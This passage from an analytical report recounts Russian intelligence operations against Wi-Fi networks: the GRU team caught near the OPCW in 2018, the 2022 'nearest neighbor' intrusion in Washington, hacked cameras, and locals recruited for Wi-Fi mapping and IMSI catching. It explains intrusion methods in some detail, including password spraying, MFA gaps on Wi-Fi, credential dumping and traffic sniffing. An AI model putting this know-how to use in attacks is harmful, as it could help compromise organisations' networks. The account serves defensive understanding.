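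Intelligence services get all the public credit for discovering the team, and the OPCW's own guards and network staff don't notice it in any of these accounts. The OPCW (2018) said in a public statement that Dutch officials had briefed its director-general about the operation on 4 October, and it thanked the Netherlands. It also said it had seen more "cyber-related activities" since early 2018 and had taken measures against them, but it didn't connect these to the car or claim any part in the discovery. The organization may have had reasons to keep quiet about a sighting, though, and the Dutch may have spoken to some of its staff confidentially in April.

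The guards and network staff would have had few signs of the operation to notice. The car was an ordinary rental in a hotel's car park, outside the OPCW's property, and its antenna was under a jacket. Equipment that only receives signals leaves no trace in the network's logs. A rogue access point is easier to detect because it has to transmit, and a monitoring system can recognize the network's name coming from the wrong device. But it isn't publicly known whether the team had started transmitting by 16:45, or whether the OPCW had such a system.

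### What the men carried with them

The team had taken some precautions. The men used many phones, disposed of the rubbish from their hotel room elsewhere, and carried €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, which would have let them avoid card payments. But other items they carried linked them to Unit 26165 and its past operations.

| Item | What it gave away |
|---|---|
| Morenets's taxi receipt | A ride to the airport on 10 April from Nesvizhsky Pereulok, the street at the back entrance of Unit 26165's barracks |
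| Mobile phones | First activation on 9 April, through the phone mast nearest the same barracks |
| Diplomatic passports | Numbers only one digit apart |
| Wi-Fi records on Serebriakov's laptop | Stays in Lausanne in September 2016 and Kuala Lumpur in December 2017 |
| A photograph on the same laptop | Serebriakov with a Russian athlete at the Rio Olympics in August 2016 |

Most of these mistakes did not lead to the team's discovery. A border officer could have noticed the passport numbers, which suggest that one office issued the passports together, but the MIVD probably learned of the rest only once it had the men's belongings. The receipt, phones and laptop then helped it identify the unit and connect the failed operation in the Netherlands with trips to three other countries.

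The team took the precaution of using new phones, which have no history that could identify their users, but these acquired one as soon as somebody on the team switched them on near the barracks. Computer Weekly reported that this happened inside GRU headquarters, but a mast record can't prove that, because a mast serves a whole neighbourhood. It is harder to understand why Morenets kept the taxi receipt when the team was so careful with its rubbish, though he may simply have wanted to claim the fare as an expense.

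Serebriakov's laptop was the most damaging evidence. Computers usually store a list of the networks they have joined so that they can reconnect automatically, and the list stays until someone deletes it. Frank Groenewegen of the Dutch security company Fox-IT, quoted by Wittich, would have expected spies on a hacking mission abroad to get a new, empty laptop, but Serebriakov had apparently brought the same one on operations for at least a year and a half.

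The carelessness led to speculation that the operation was a cover for something else, which the MIVD neither confirmed nor denied, according to Computer Weekly. A cover operation seems unlikely, because a decoy team would have had no reason to carry evidence of real operations in Lausanne and Kuala Lumpur. Exposing those operations also harmed the GRU more than the failure in The Hague did. Erik de Jong, also of Fox-IT, warned against concluding that the GRU was amateurish. He said the MIVD had presented a shortened account of what went wrong for the attackers and left out what went right.

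### The planned journey to Spiez

The four men had train tickets from The Hague to Bern for 17 April, the day after their car rental ended. They also had printed pictures of Russian diplomatic buildings in Bern and Geneva. On 9 April, the day before the flight to Amsterdam, Serebriakov had looked up the Spiez laboratory, a Swiss institute that the OPCW accredits to analyse chemical warfare agents. Prosecutors say the laboratory had analysed the poison from Salisbury and was the team's next target.

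The GRU could have learned from public statements that the Spiez laboratory was involved. On 27 March, when journalists asked whether Switzerland would take diplomatic measures against Russia, the Swiss foreign ministry replied that it was waiting for the results of the investigation. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) interprets this answer as all but confirming Spiez's involvement. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, publicly named the laboratory that April, and the laboratory's spokesman would not comment.

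The evidence for the Spiez plan is indirect. The tickets were for Bern, and neither the Dutch nor the Americans have described how the team would have attacked the laboratory. But the online search and the tickets make the plan very likely. It would also have made sense for the GRU, because Spiez presumably had its own results from the Salisbury samples, and the team might have learned something there about the OPCW's investigation even if it had failed in The Hague.

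### Russia's explanation

The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed the Dutch accusations as "big fantasies". On 8 October, Lavrov called the visit "routine". TASS's *Nothing secret about Russian specialists’ Hague trip, Lavrov assures* reports him saying that the men "did not hide" when they arrived, checked in to a hotel and visited the embassy. He said the Dutch then detained them without explanation, refused to let them contact the embassy and asked them to leave, which made it all look like a misunderstanding. According to The Moscow Times (2018), Lavrov also said the Dutch had not protested to Russia in April.

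In a separate statement carried by the Russian news agency Interfax, the ministry said the men were going to use the equipment to test how well the Russian embassy's computer systems could withstand an attack. It also said Russian envoys often stayed at the Marriott.

Parts of this are true or plausible. The men did arrive openly, with an embassy official. The pictures of Russian diplomatic buildings in Switzerland would also fit a team of security testers touring embassies. The Dutch have not described any protest before October, when they summoned Russia's representative, but their silence is weak evidence that the visit was innocent. Abels, another scholar in Leiden University's collection, noted that countries used to send exposed spies home quietly.

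With this explanation, the ministry also concedes that the four men were technical specialists travelling for the Russian state, with equipment suitable for attacking a network. The two sides still disagree about which network the equipment was meant for, and the evidence strongly favours the Dutch account. A test of an embassy's Wi-Fi would normally take place at the embassy, but this team parked next to the OPCW and pointed its antenna at it. One of the team's laptops contained research on the organization, including its location, and Minin had taken photographs during the scouting. A security test doesn't explain why Serebriakov looked up a chemical weapons laboratory, or why Morenets tried to destroy a phone.

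Most of this evidence comes from the MIVD, which controlled the equipment and chose what to show. But Lavrov did not address the evidence on 8 October, and Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, asked the Dutch to submit specific information through official channels. Lavrov mainly attacked the timing, which does not change what the Dutch found in the car in April. He suggested that the Dutch wanted to distract from difficult questions facing the EU and NATO, or to influence an OPCW meeting that week, where Western governments would push to let the organization name those responsible for chemical attacks. Bijleveld said the Dutch went public when they did because the US charges, due the same afternoon, would reveal the operation anyway.

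### What the GRU wanted, and whether it would have worked

Eichelsheim said the technical evidence didn't show why the GRU had targeted the OPCW, and only pointed out that the operation coincided with the Salisbury and Douma investigations. The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked why Russia would attack the organization investigating the Novichok case if it weren't guilty. But the attack is weak evidence of guilt, because a government facing such an accusation would want to know what the investigators had found whether or not it was responsible.

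The timing makes it less likely that the GRU only wanted to learn the OPCW's Salisbury conclusion early. Prosecutors say the OPCW sent out statements about that investigation on or about 11 and 12 April, before the team turned on its equipment. The GRU might still have wanted the underlying laboratory data, internal correspondence that Russia could use to discredit the findings, or access in time for the Douma investigation. The unit had already published stolen and sometimes altered documents from anti-doping agencies, so a similar leak is a reasonable guess. The four officers may not have known the purpose, since they only had to get into the network and hand the access to Moscow.

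The MIVD might have learned more by letting the team continue and watching what it looked for, as investigators sometimes do after a network intrusion. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* suggests that the service might have felt freer to do this if the target had been a Dutch government agency. The OPCW, however, is an international organization that the Netherlands must protect as its host, and the team's equipment was already running.

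The MIVD stopped the operation early, so it is also unclear whether it would have succeeded. Eichelsheim said the team had not breached the OPCW's security. Bijleveld wrote in her letter that the officers were still preparing to hack the networks, while Eichelsheim called the running equipment a direct threat. Both can be correct, since a team can collect logins for hours before it tries to use one. The Dutch have not said how long the equipment had been on or whether it had captured anything.

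Success would have depended largely on how staff logged in to the OPCW's Wi-Fi, which is not public. If they used passwords, a rogue access point might have collected them. Certificate-based login would have prevented this, though perhaps not an attack on a flaw in the Wi-Fi equipment. Groenewegen speculated that the team might have used such a flaw, one unknown to the manufacturer, or guessed passwords. The timing may also have been a problem, because at a quarter to five on a Friday many of the people whose devices the team wanted to reach were probably about to go home. However, the car was available until Monday, so the team could have tried again on another working day before leaving for Switzerland.

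It is also unclear whether the GRU had tried to hack the OPCW remotely before it sent the team. An earlier remote attempt would fit the practice that prosecutors describe, and it is plausible given the increase in hostile activity that the OPCW noticed from early 2018. Computer Weekly, citing British intelligence, reports that the GRU had tried phishing first and failed. But in its statement of 4 October, the UK Government describes a remote attempt on the OPCW's computers at some point in April, by a GRU hacking group known as Sandworm, and dates the phishing emails to OPCW employees to May, after the Dutch had sent the four men home. Those emails came from hackers in Russia who pretended to be the Swiss federal authorities.

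## Washington, 2022: breaking in through a neighbour's computer

When US prosecutors charged seven GRU officers in October 2018, some experts doubted that the charges would achieve anything, since the men would probably never stand trial. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, disagreed on Twitter the day the charges came out. He pointed out that the officers had been travelling to reach "hard targets" and predicted that they "won't be able to do that anymore". TechTarget's *GRU indictment accuses 7 Russians in global cyberattacks* reproduces the post.

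The prediction seems to have held for the four men the Dutch caught in The Hague. No government has reported a later trip by any of them. Their names, photographs and passport numbers are public, and the EU has had them under sanctions, including a travel ban, since July 2020. Russia could give them passports in new names, but they could still be recognised at any border where officers compare faces with a watchlist.

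The exposure did not end their careers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2025) updates the reasons for the sanctions and still describes all four as members of the GRU. It also states that Serebriakov has led Sandworm, the hacking group affiliated with Unit 74455, since spring 2022. That unit specializes in destructive attacks. According to the UK Government, Ukraine's security service blames it for a December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, a telecommunications company with 24 million customers. If the EU's date for the promotion is right, the attack happened under Serebriakov's command.

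British documents partly confirm the promotion. A sanctions notice from the UK government (2025) calls Serebriakov a member of Unit 74455 without mentioning a command, but the UK profile of the GRU lists both him and Morenets among its leadership. Morenets seems to have stayed in Unit 26165, since the British reasons for sanctioning him, reproduced by the Government of Jersey (2025), describe him as a member of that unit.

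Shortly before Serebriakov reportedly took over Sandworm, Unit 26165 broke into an office Wi-Fi network in Washington without sending anyone there. No public information links any of the four men to that operation.

### How the hackers reached the Wi-Fi

On 4 February 2022, twenty days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the security company Volexity detected an intruder on a server in Washington belonging to a customer it has not named. Volexity concluded that the hackers wanted data from people with expertise on Ukraine and from projects there. The hackers had broken into an organization close to the target and used one of its computers to join the target's Wi-Fi, a method that Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024) named in *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*.

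The hackers first guessed passwords for the target's internet services. Trying thousands of passwords on one account usually locks it, so they used "password spraying", which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. According to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024), this gave them valid logins for three employees. They couldn't use these logins over the internet, because the target required multi-factor authentication there. But many login pages show the second-factor prompt only after a correct password is entered, so an intruder can confirm a guess without getting in.

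The target's office Wi-Fi required only the same usernames and passwords, so the hackers could log in without a second factor. TechSpot lists this among the elements of the attack as "two-factor authentication bypass", though the hackers didn't defeat the second factor itself.

The hackers were still thousands of miles out of range, so they looked for a way into the networks of nearby buildings. Help Net Security's *Faraway Russian hackers breached US organization via Wi-Fi* (2024) reports that one neighbouring organization let staff connect to its virtual private network from outside with only a username and password. The hackers got in with stolen logins, then searched the network for a computer that had both a cable connection and a Wi-Fi adapter, such as a laptop with a network cable plugged in.

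The cable matters because a Wi-Fi adapter normally joins one network at a time. If the hackers had been controlling a laptop over the neighbour's Wi-Fi, switching its adapter to the target's network would probably have cut them off. With a cable carrying their commands, the adapter was free to join the target's network. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking operations, records that they collected information on wireless networks within range of a hacked computer. Once they had found the target's network, they logged in with an employee's name and password, so its access point received a valid login from a nearby device.

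The hackers also controlled a computer at a third organization in the area. From there they connected by Wi-Fi to both the neighbour and the target, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack*. They therefore used the same method on the neighbour as on the target. It isn't clear how the hackers got into the third organization, or why they wanted a second route. They may have hacked it earlier and found that it was within Wi-Fi range of the other two, or wanted a backup in case they lost access to the neighbour's network. TechSpot counts up to three networks before the final target, but SecurityWeek and Help Net Security describe only two.

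### Inside the target's network

From the Wi-Fi, the hackers used an account with no special privileges to log in to a server through Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling another computer remotely. Volexity spotted them trying to copy protected parts of the Windows registry, which hold scrambled passwords for that machine. They also copied the central database of scrambled passwords for the whole organization. Windows locks this file while it is in use, so they made a snapshot of the disk, a normal step in taking backups, and copied the file from there.

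Reading these files usually requires administrator rights, which the account lacked. The hackers probably got those rights through a flaw in the Windows print spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. MITRE describes the flaw as a zero-day, meaning the hackers exploited it before Microsoft had a fix.

For most other tasks they used programs that come with Windows. They compressed the data with PowerShell, redirected connections with a network configuration tool, and used Cipher to overwrite files they had deleted. Volexity had never seen hackers use Cipher for this purpose. Security software has difficulty detecting such intrusions because administrators use the same programs every day. Volexity says the hackers moved between the organizations' networks without malware, though they did use a tool of their own on the target's machines.

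According to MITRE's entry, the hackers sent the stolen data out through public-facing web servers. If so, they needed the neighbour's Wi-Fi to get in but could get the data out over the internet, so a defender who watches only the Wi-Fi could miss the theft.

Volexity's investigation took a month and a half. The hackers went quiet for about a month, and Volexity believed that its countermeasures were working. Then the hackers returned through the guest Wi-Fi. One machine was accessible from both the guest Wi-Fi and the wired network, where the valuable data was, although the target had believed that the two networks were completely separate. Nobody had reset the password of one of the accounts the hackers had stolen, and they went through that machine to reach the data again.

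The hackers' return suggests that they still controlled a computer near the target, or could quickly get control of one. Closing their first route into the office network had therefore done little to stop them from operating nearby, and any other network within range was a possible way in.

### Finding the source and identifying the hackers

A device has to be nearby to join an office's Wi-Fi, so the login could have come from a car in the street, as in The Hague. The "domain name leakage" that TechSpot mentions apparently pointed to a building instead. A Windows computer that belongs to an organization's network often looks for that network's servers by name, even on someone else's Wi-Fi, and anyone recording the traffic can read the name. Here the name led to an organization across the street. Kyiv Post reports that the neighbour cooperated with the investigators, who found the hacked laptop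 there.

The investigators needed that cooperation because Volexity worked for the target and had no right to examine anyone else's computers. If the neighbour had refused, the target could have changed its own passwords and Wi-Fi settings, but the hackers would have kept control of the neighbour's laptop.

Identifying the hackers took much longer. They had used so many standard Windows programs that they left few traces typical of a particular group. In April 2024 Microsoft published research on GooseEgg, a tool that APT28 (which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard) had used since at least 2020 to exploit the print spooler flaw. The file names and locations in the research matched the ones Volexity had recorded in Washington. Microsoft considers the tool unique to the group, so Volexity attributed the intrusion to APT28 with "high confidence".

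The match is strong evidence. Volexity had collected its traces two years before Microsoft published the names, so nobody could have copied them from Microsoft's research to incriminate the GRU. The target's work on Ukraine is also consistent with a GRU operation. But the attribution depends on Microsoft's judgement that no other group had the tool. Governments have said much less about this case than about the one in The Hague, and the UK profile doesn't list it among the incidents linked to Unit 26165.

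MITRE's entry dates the campaign from early February 2022 to November 2024, a span of almost three years. The end date is probably a mistake. MITRE's only source for it is Volexity's report, which Koessel and colleagues published on 22 November 2024. The published details of the intrusion come from Volexity's investigation in 2022. MITRE seems to have recorded the publication date as the date the hackers were last seen. The evidence therefore shows one operation lasting some weeks or months, including the hackers' return, and doesn't show that the GRU was still using the method in 2024.

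### Compared with a team in a car

Volexity writes that the nearest neighbor attack "effectively amounts to a close access operation", except that nobody can identify or detain the operator on the spot. This limits the damage when something goes wrong. In The Hague, the GRU lost its equipment, could no longer use four officers abroad, and had earlier trips to three other countries exposed. The hackers in Washington lost a route into one network and were back about a month later.

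They did leave more evidence on computers than a team that only listens, because they had to log in at every stage. Each organization they passed through might have noticed them or kept records that investigators could use later. They still risked detection, but the consequences were milder.

The Washington operation was probably cheaper too, since it required no flights, hotels or rental car. However, the hackers had to break into two extra organizations whose data may not have interested them, and nobody has published how long that took. A team in a car might get within range of the target's Wi-Fi in an afternoon. Remote hackers could spend weeks looking for a suitable computer, but they could work on several targets at once and abandon any that proved too difficult.

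A travelling team has better control over range because it can park where reception is good and point a directional antenna at the building. An office laptop has small antennas and stays where its owner put it, so the method works only if the target's signal reaches that desk. But the laptop runs on mains power and can stay there for months without giving a guard any reason to ask about it.

The team in The Hague also had equipment for intercepting logins. The Washington hackers apparently didn't try to do this, and they already had valid logins before they joined the Wi-Fi. An ordinary laptop can sometimes intercept logins by imitating a network, but many adapters do this badly, and the hackers would have had to install extra software that might have given them away. A computer across the street would have been much less useful to them if the three employees had chosen passwords that nobody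 could guess.

The GRU's officers targeted a travelling employee in Lausanne. Hackers can't do that through a hacked office computer, but they can attack the hotel network. Microsoft (2026) reported that, since early May, a group it calls Storm-2945 had been manipulating traffic on networks with captive portals, the login pages guests see when they join public Wi-Fi. The hackers redirected users through servers they controlled. The affected networks had similar equipment and management systems, which suggests the hackers may have reached many venues through shared services. Microsoft is still investigating how they got in.

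*Russian Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Tokens* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Microsoft links this group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, not the GRU. The affected venues include hotels and conference centres around the world. The remote method has a far greater reach than two officers with antennas, who could work on a couple of hotels in one city, but it depends on a weakness in the venues' systems.

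The nearest neighbor attack also depends on somebody else's security. In Washington the hackers needed a nearby organization with a poorly protected way in from the internet and a computer with the right connections. Hackers have many candidates on a busy city street but may have none near an isolated site. The target can't set its neighbours' password rules and usually doesn't know what they are.

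Hackers abroad also struggle to judge which neighbours would be useful. A map shows who occupies the building opposite, but not whether the target's Wi-Fi reaches its third floor. *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy* (Uren, 2025) suggests that an on-site survey of the Wi-Fi networks around a target would help with such attacks. As far as anyone knows, the Washington hackers had no such survey and instead checked which networks their hacked computers could detect.

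### Cameras as remote observers

Hackers can also watch a location through equipment already there. On 10 July 2026, the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD (2026) warned that Russian state hackers were systematically spying through internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. The services had found a small number of hacked cameras along Dutch military transport routes. NL Times' *Dutch spy agencies* (2026) reported that some of the cameras in the operation belonged to businesses and that the services had warned companies along those routes.

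According to The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks*, the hackers scan the internet for cameras, identify the manufacturer, and get in through default passwords or outdated software. Image-recognition software then searches the video for military vehicles and their cargo. The Dutch services say Russia has used hacked cameras in Ukraine to locate soldiers and then tried to kill them. The services have not seen Russia use the images for attacks elsewhere.

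The Dutch attribute the operation to "at least one" Russian service but do not name it. Unit 26165 is a likely candidate. In May 2025, more than 20 agencies linked it to an earlier campaign against cameras, according to Security Management's *Joint Advisory Warns of Russian Campaign*. The UK Government lists the Netherlands among the countries affected between 2022 and 2024. Moscow denies hacking Western countries. Dutch intelligence officers once used the same technique to watch APT29, another Russian hacking group, through security cameras they had hacked, according to Censys' *Inside Russia's Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign*.

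A hacked camera can replace some of the scouting that Sotnikov and Minin did in The Hague. One that overlooks a car park could show when staff arrive, which entrances they use and how often a guard passes, without anyone standing outside taking photographs. But its view is fixed unless the owner installed a model that can turn, and it can't measure whether a Wi-Fi signal reaches the street.

### Exposure, cost or better defences

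The GRU may have begun working through other people's equipment because the Dutch had caught its officers. The timing roughly fits, since governments have disclosed no trip by Unit 26165's hackers after April 2018, and the Washington intrusion followed less than four years later. Alperovitch's argument would also explain the change, because each exposed team leaves the GRU with fewer trained officers who can travel.

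However, if the security company FireEye's attribution is correct, the unit was already attacking hotels' Wi-Fi systems remotely by July 2017. It still sent teams to Kuala Lumpur that December and to The Hague the following April, so it was using both methods before anyone had exposed the teams.

Washington is also a poor test because the GRU might never have sent officers there. The American indictment describes no trip to the United States, even though the unit hacked or tried to hack several American organizations. The unit may have considered American territory too dangerous well before 2018. In that case the neighbour's laptop gave it access to a Wi-Fi network it would otherwise have had to leave alone, rather than replacing a trip.

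Volexity emphasizes that, over several years, organizations had added multi-factor authentication to their internet-facing services or taken those services offline, but hadn't given Wi-Fi the same care. Hackers whose passwords no longer worked over the internet therefore had good reason to try them on Wi-Fi. That doesn't explain why these hackers went through a neighbour, because a team in a parked car could have used the same passwords.

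Convenience could explain that choice. Once hackers have the skills to break into one organization, breaking into the one across the street takes little more than time, and they don't need permission to travel. The SVR-linked hotel campaign makes this more plausible, because those hackers also chose to reach travellers remotely, even though the 2018 case had exposed no SVR officers. Still, nobody knows whether the SVR used to send people to hotels and stopped, so the comparison is weak evidence.

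The effects of exposure and cost are also hard to separate. Publishing an officer's name makes sending teams abroad more expensive, because the GRU has to train a replacement and work harder to conceal the next team. Even if the GRU chose the Washington method only because it was cheaper, the events of 2018 may have contributed to the difference in cost. The pandemic may have contributed too, because it made foreign travel slower and more conspicuous in 2020 and 2021.

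The exposure didn't persuade the GRU to hack less. The EU says it remains active, and The Record's *Russian hackers sanctioned by European Council for attacks on EU and Ukraine* reports that coordinated sanctions have had no obvious effect on the volume or impact of Russian attacks. This doesn't contradict Alperovitch's prediction, which was about a small group of officers and one way of working.

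The lack of known trips since 2018 also does not prove that the GRU stopped making them. It could have sent unidentified officers, whose trips might have stayed secret without another seizure like the one in The Hague.

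## Recruited proxies in Europe, 2022 to 2026

An intelligence service can pay someone who already lives near the target instead of sending an officer or hacking a neighbour's computer. A recruited proxy is someone who isn't an intelligence officer but carries out tasks for one, often after answering an offer on a messaging app. Uren writes that Russian services have recruited locals across Europe since at least 2022 for sabotage, surveillance and graffiti. In September 2025, Dutch police arrested two 17-year-olds over the mapping of Wi-Fi networks in The Hague. Uren considered hiring locals to help with hacking a new development.

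### Why Russian services hire people

Much of Russia's spying in Europe used to depend on officers who posed as diplomats. An embassy job gave an officer a reason to live in the country, immunity from prosecution, and time to scout buildings, meet informants and hand over cash. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled large numbers of these officers. Countries in the Schengen area, where people can mostly cross borders without checks, also tightened their visa rules. Both measures made it harder for Russian services to work in Europe, according to the MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), a public annual report. The services responded partly by recruiting agents online.

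In its annual report for 2024, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, also wrote that Russia increasingly had to rely on criminals, and on people and organizations that offered their services, because its officers had lost their cover and postings. Other countries also use criminals in this way, and the AIVD (2026) has since learned more about how foreign states sometimes use criminal networks in the Netherlands.

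The expulsions probably made trips by officers harder too. In 2018 an embassy official met the GRU team at Schiphol and took it through customs. A smaller embassy staff gives a visiting team less help and is easier for the host country to watch.

Still, the expulsions can't fully explain the use of proxies. British prosecutors charged a ring of Bulgarians with spying for Russia from August 2020, a year and a half before the invasion, so Russian services were already using outsiders for risky work when they still had plenty of officers in Europe. The war also gave them more to watch, such as arms deliveries and the training of Ukrainian soldiers, than their few remaining officers could cover. The MIVD itself calls the expulsions and visa rules only part of the reason.

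### From the client to the person on the street

In DutchNews.nl's *Foreign governments are “turning to ordinary citizens as agents”* (2026), Youssef Ait Daoud, who directs intelligence at a Dutch police unit for national threats, said a stranger may ask someone online whether they want to set fire to something for €5,000. The sender doesn't mention Russia or Iran, so the recruit may not know who is paying. Ait Daoud said this has shifted police work from professional spies to ordinary citizens who want money.

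The person who makes the offer may not be an intelligence officer either. The MIVD describes networks with three layers: coordinators, facilitators and "low-level" agents, who carry out the task. It doesn't say how they divide the rest of the work, but a coordinator presumably decides what the service needs, and a facilitator finds recruits, pays them and passes on instructions. The agent knows a username and an address. Police who arrest the agent still have to identify the facilitator before they can get closer to the service.

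Splitting a job into small tasks also makes each one look less serious. One person can photograph an entrance, another can note when the guards change, and a third can walk past with a device that records Wi-Fi networks. None of them needs to know about the others or about the hackers who will use the results. Recruits may also hand out some of the tasks themselves. In The Hague, prosecutors suspect one teenager of giving instructions to the other two.

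Hacktivist groups, which present themselves as politically motivated volunteers, can add another layer between the GRU and its recruits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Authorities Arrest Teens in Foreign Interference Case* names NoName057(16) and Killnet as examples of groups that experts say Russia uses to keep its role deniable. A teenager who wouldn't knowingly work for the GRU might help such a group for excitement or status, and then accept money as well.

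### What the service gains and loses

The GRU loses much less from a failed operation when it uses a proxy. It lost the use of four travelling officers in The Hague in 2018, whereas an arrested teenager can reveal only a chat account, the instructions and perhaps a payment. The recruit also takes on the legal risk, because someone without a diplomatic passport is prosecuted rather than expelled.

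A proxy is also less conspicuous than a visiting officer. In 2018 the MIVD noticed the GRU officers within about a day. A local teenager on a pavement in The Hague does not look unusual and can return the following week.

Deniability is of limited help to Russia because governments assign blame without waiting for proof in court. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, called the 2025 arrests part of Russia's "hybrid attacks on Europe" while prosecutors were still refusing to confirm any Russian link. But the layers of intermediaries do make it hard to establish which service gave the order, and so which officers to charge or sanction.

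In return, the service gives up skill and control. Uren doubts that Dutch teenagers can replace trained Russian hackers but thinks they are cheaper, less risky and good enough for some tasks. One such task is Wi-Fi mapping. The recruit walks through an area with a cheap device, and the client can check the resulting file from abroad, for instance by looking for networks it expects to find there. Breaking into a network is harder to delegate, because the person on site may have to change a setting, try another antenna or recognize that a guard has become suspicious.

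A service could have a recruit park a car or leave a bag containing equipment that a hacker operates over a mobile connection. The equipment in The Hague in 2018 could already work that way. But nobody has accused the recruits in the Dutch, British or Latvian cases of helping with this, and the service would have to trust a stranger with equipment that could expose its methods.

Recruits are also bad at keeping secrets. They may use their own phones, involve friends or exaggerate what they have done to get paid. Undercover police can also join the open Telegram channels that attract teenagers. The MIVD considers the layered networks successful for sabotage but doesn't expect them to replace the Russian services' older methods, which are proven and more secure. Proxies therefore seem to supplement trained officers and remote hackers.

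### The Hague, September 2025

Dutch police arrested two 17-year-old boys on 22 September 2025. Three days later a judge kept one in pre-trial detention and placed the other under house arrest. Prosecutors confirmed that the case concerned suspected "foreign interference" but declined to confirm any Russian link. The Moscow Times (2025) recounts press reports that pro-Russian hackers had contacted the boys over Telegram. One boy's father told the newspaper De Telegraaf that his son was accused of carrying a "Wi-Fi sniffer", a device that records nearby wireless networks, past Europol, Eurojust and the Canadian embassy.

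The father described his son as a gamer who was good with computers, was fascinated by hacking and worked part-time in a supermarket. Police had arrested the son while he was doing his homework.

On 17 October the prosecutors described a third suspect, also 17, whom the police had questioned but not arrested because of a "limited role". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Teen Tied to Russian Hackers in Dutch Cyber Espionage Probe*, prosecutors said one of the three had been in contact with a hacker group affiliated with the Russian government. They suspected him of instructing the other two to map Wi-Fi networks in The Hague on several occasions, and of selling the results to the client for an undisclosed amount.

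The father's account is still the main source for the route past the three buildings, but the route is plausible. The MIVD later wrote that a minor had mapped the networks of embassies and other organizations in the city. Eurojust, an EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, would be an obvious target for Russia because it hosts the team investigating alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Europol said it had no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, which is consistent with the allegation because a sniffer only picks up network traffic.

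### What a walk with a sniffer collects

An access point broadcasts its network's name, hardware address, radio channel and login type about ten times a second so that devices can find it. A phone displays only the names, but a sniffer can save all of this, along with each signal's strength and the time. If the sniffer also records its own position, software can plot the readings on a map. A signal that grows stronger toward one corner of a building and then fades probably comes from an access point near that corner. Walking past several times improves the estimate and shows which networks are permanent.

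Such a map would show hackers where the target's signal reaches public ground, so they wouldn't have to spend two days scouting, as the officers did in 2018. It may also reveal a forgotten access point that still uses a shared password in a building where everything else requires individual logins. It would also give them the network names and settings that a rogue access point has to copy.

The announcements show that a network uses enterprise Wi-Fi, but not whether its users log in with passwords or certificates. The person with the sniffer usually has to record a device joining the network, or try to join it, to find that out. Prosecutors allege only that the boy mapped Wi-Fi networks. Some press reports suggested that he had also intercepted data, but most of what he could have picked up outside a well-run office would have been encrypted.

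The map could be most useful to hackers who never come to The Hague but want to carry out a nearest neighbor attack. If they already control hundreds of office computers but don't know exactly where each one is, they can have each computer list the access points it receives and compare the hardware addresses with the map. A computer that receives an embassy's access point is close enough to try the embassy's Wi-Fi. The map also shows which companies around the embassy are worth hacking first.

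Hobbyists have published data of this kind in online databases for years, but it can be old, and few hobbyists walk around a particular embassy several times. Paying someone to do the walk gives the client fresh readings from the buildings it chooses. The walk could also have been a test of whether the boys would follow instructions, before the client asked for something more difficult.

### Who the client was, and what happened to the case

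Dutch prosecutors said in October 2025 that the client, a hacker group, was affiliated with the Russian government. In April 2026 the MIVD called it a "self-appointed" pro-Russian hacktivist group. The two descriptions are compatible, since the MIVD also writes of pro-Russian attackers who stand at some distance from the government but have its support. Neither description mentions the GRU. The case involves the same city and the same interest in Wi-Fi as that of the officers caught in 2018, but no Dutch authority has linked the teenagers to Unit 26165.

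It is also unclear why the boy cooperated. De Telegraaf reported that the hackers had pressured him because they had his address, and one father told the paper that "many others" from the boys' school or neighbourhood had joined the same Telegram channels. DutchNews.nl's *Three teenagers investigated for suspected spying for Russia* (2025) reports that prosecutors found no sign of coercion or that others around the three were involved. The prosecutors had the seized devices and probably knew more than the father, but they spoke less than a month after the arrests and presented their finding on coercion as provisional.

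The tip that led to the arrests came from the MIVD, in a formal notice to the prosecutors. Early reports credited the AIVD, which had also worked on the investigation. Uren suspects that Russian operations keep coming to light in the Netherlands because Dutch counterintelligence is good, and expects recruiters are looking for similar helpers in other countries. Germany's government has run a campaign warning young people not to become a "disposable agent".

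By mid-October 2025 all three boys were back with their families. The authorities have announced no trial or verdict since then, so the accusations remain unproved. Dutch courts normally try minors behind closed doors, so the case may have continued without public notice.

If the case reaches a verdict, a recent change in Dutch law may be important. Since 15 May 2025 it has been a crime to give a foreign government sensitive information, even if it isn't a state secret, or to do other things on its behalf that can seriously harm Dutch interests. The maximum sentence is normally eight years, though juvenile law usually allows much less. The names and positions of Wi-Fi networks are hardly secret, since any phone on the pavement can pick them up, but collecting them for a foreign government could be a crime. The court might therefore have to decide whether the hacker group was acting for the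 Russian government or merely sympathized with it.

### The Bulgarian ring and the base in Stuttgart

The Bulgarian ring in Britain was far more capable than the teenagers. In March 2025 a London jury convicted three Bulgarians of conspiring to spy for Russia, and three others had already pleaded guilty. Orlin Roussev led the ring from a former guest house in the English seaside town of Great Yarmouth. Prosecutors said he took instructions over Telegram from Jan Marsalek, a fugitive former executive of the German payments company Wirecard, who acted as a go-between for Russian intelligence.

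In late 2022 Roussev and Marsalek believed that Ukrainian soldiers were training on the American Patriot air-defence system at Patch Barracks, a US base in Stuttgart. Prosecutors said the ring planned to use IMSI catchers near the base to identify the soldiers' phones.

An IMSI is the number that identifies a SIM card to the phone network. When a phone connects to a new mast, the mast can request this number. An IMSI catcher imitates a mast, requests the number from every phone in range, and can then release the phones back to the real network. Their owners may notice only a brief loss of signal. The newest mobile networks encrypt the number, but a catcher can often force a phone onto an older standard that doesn't encrypt it.

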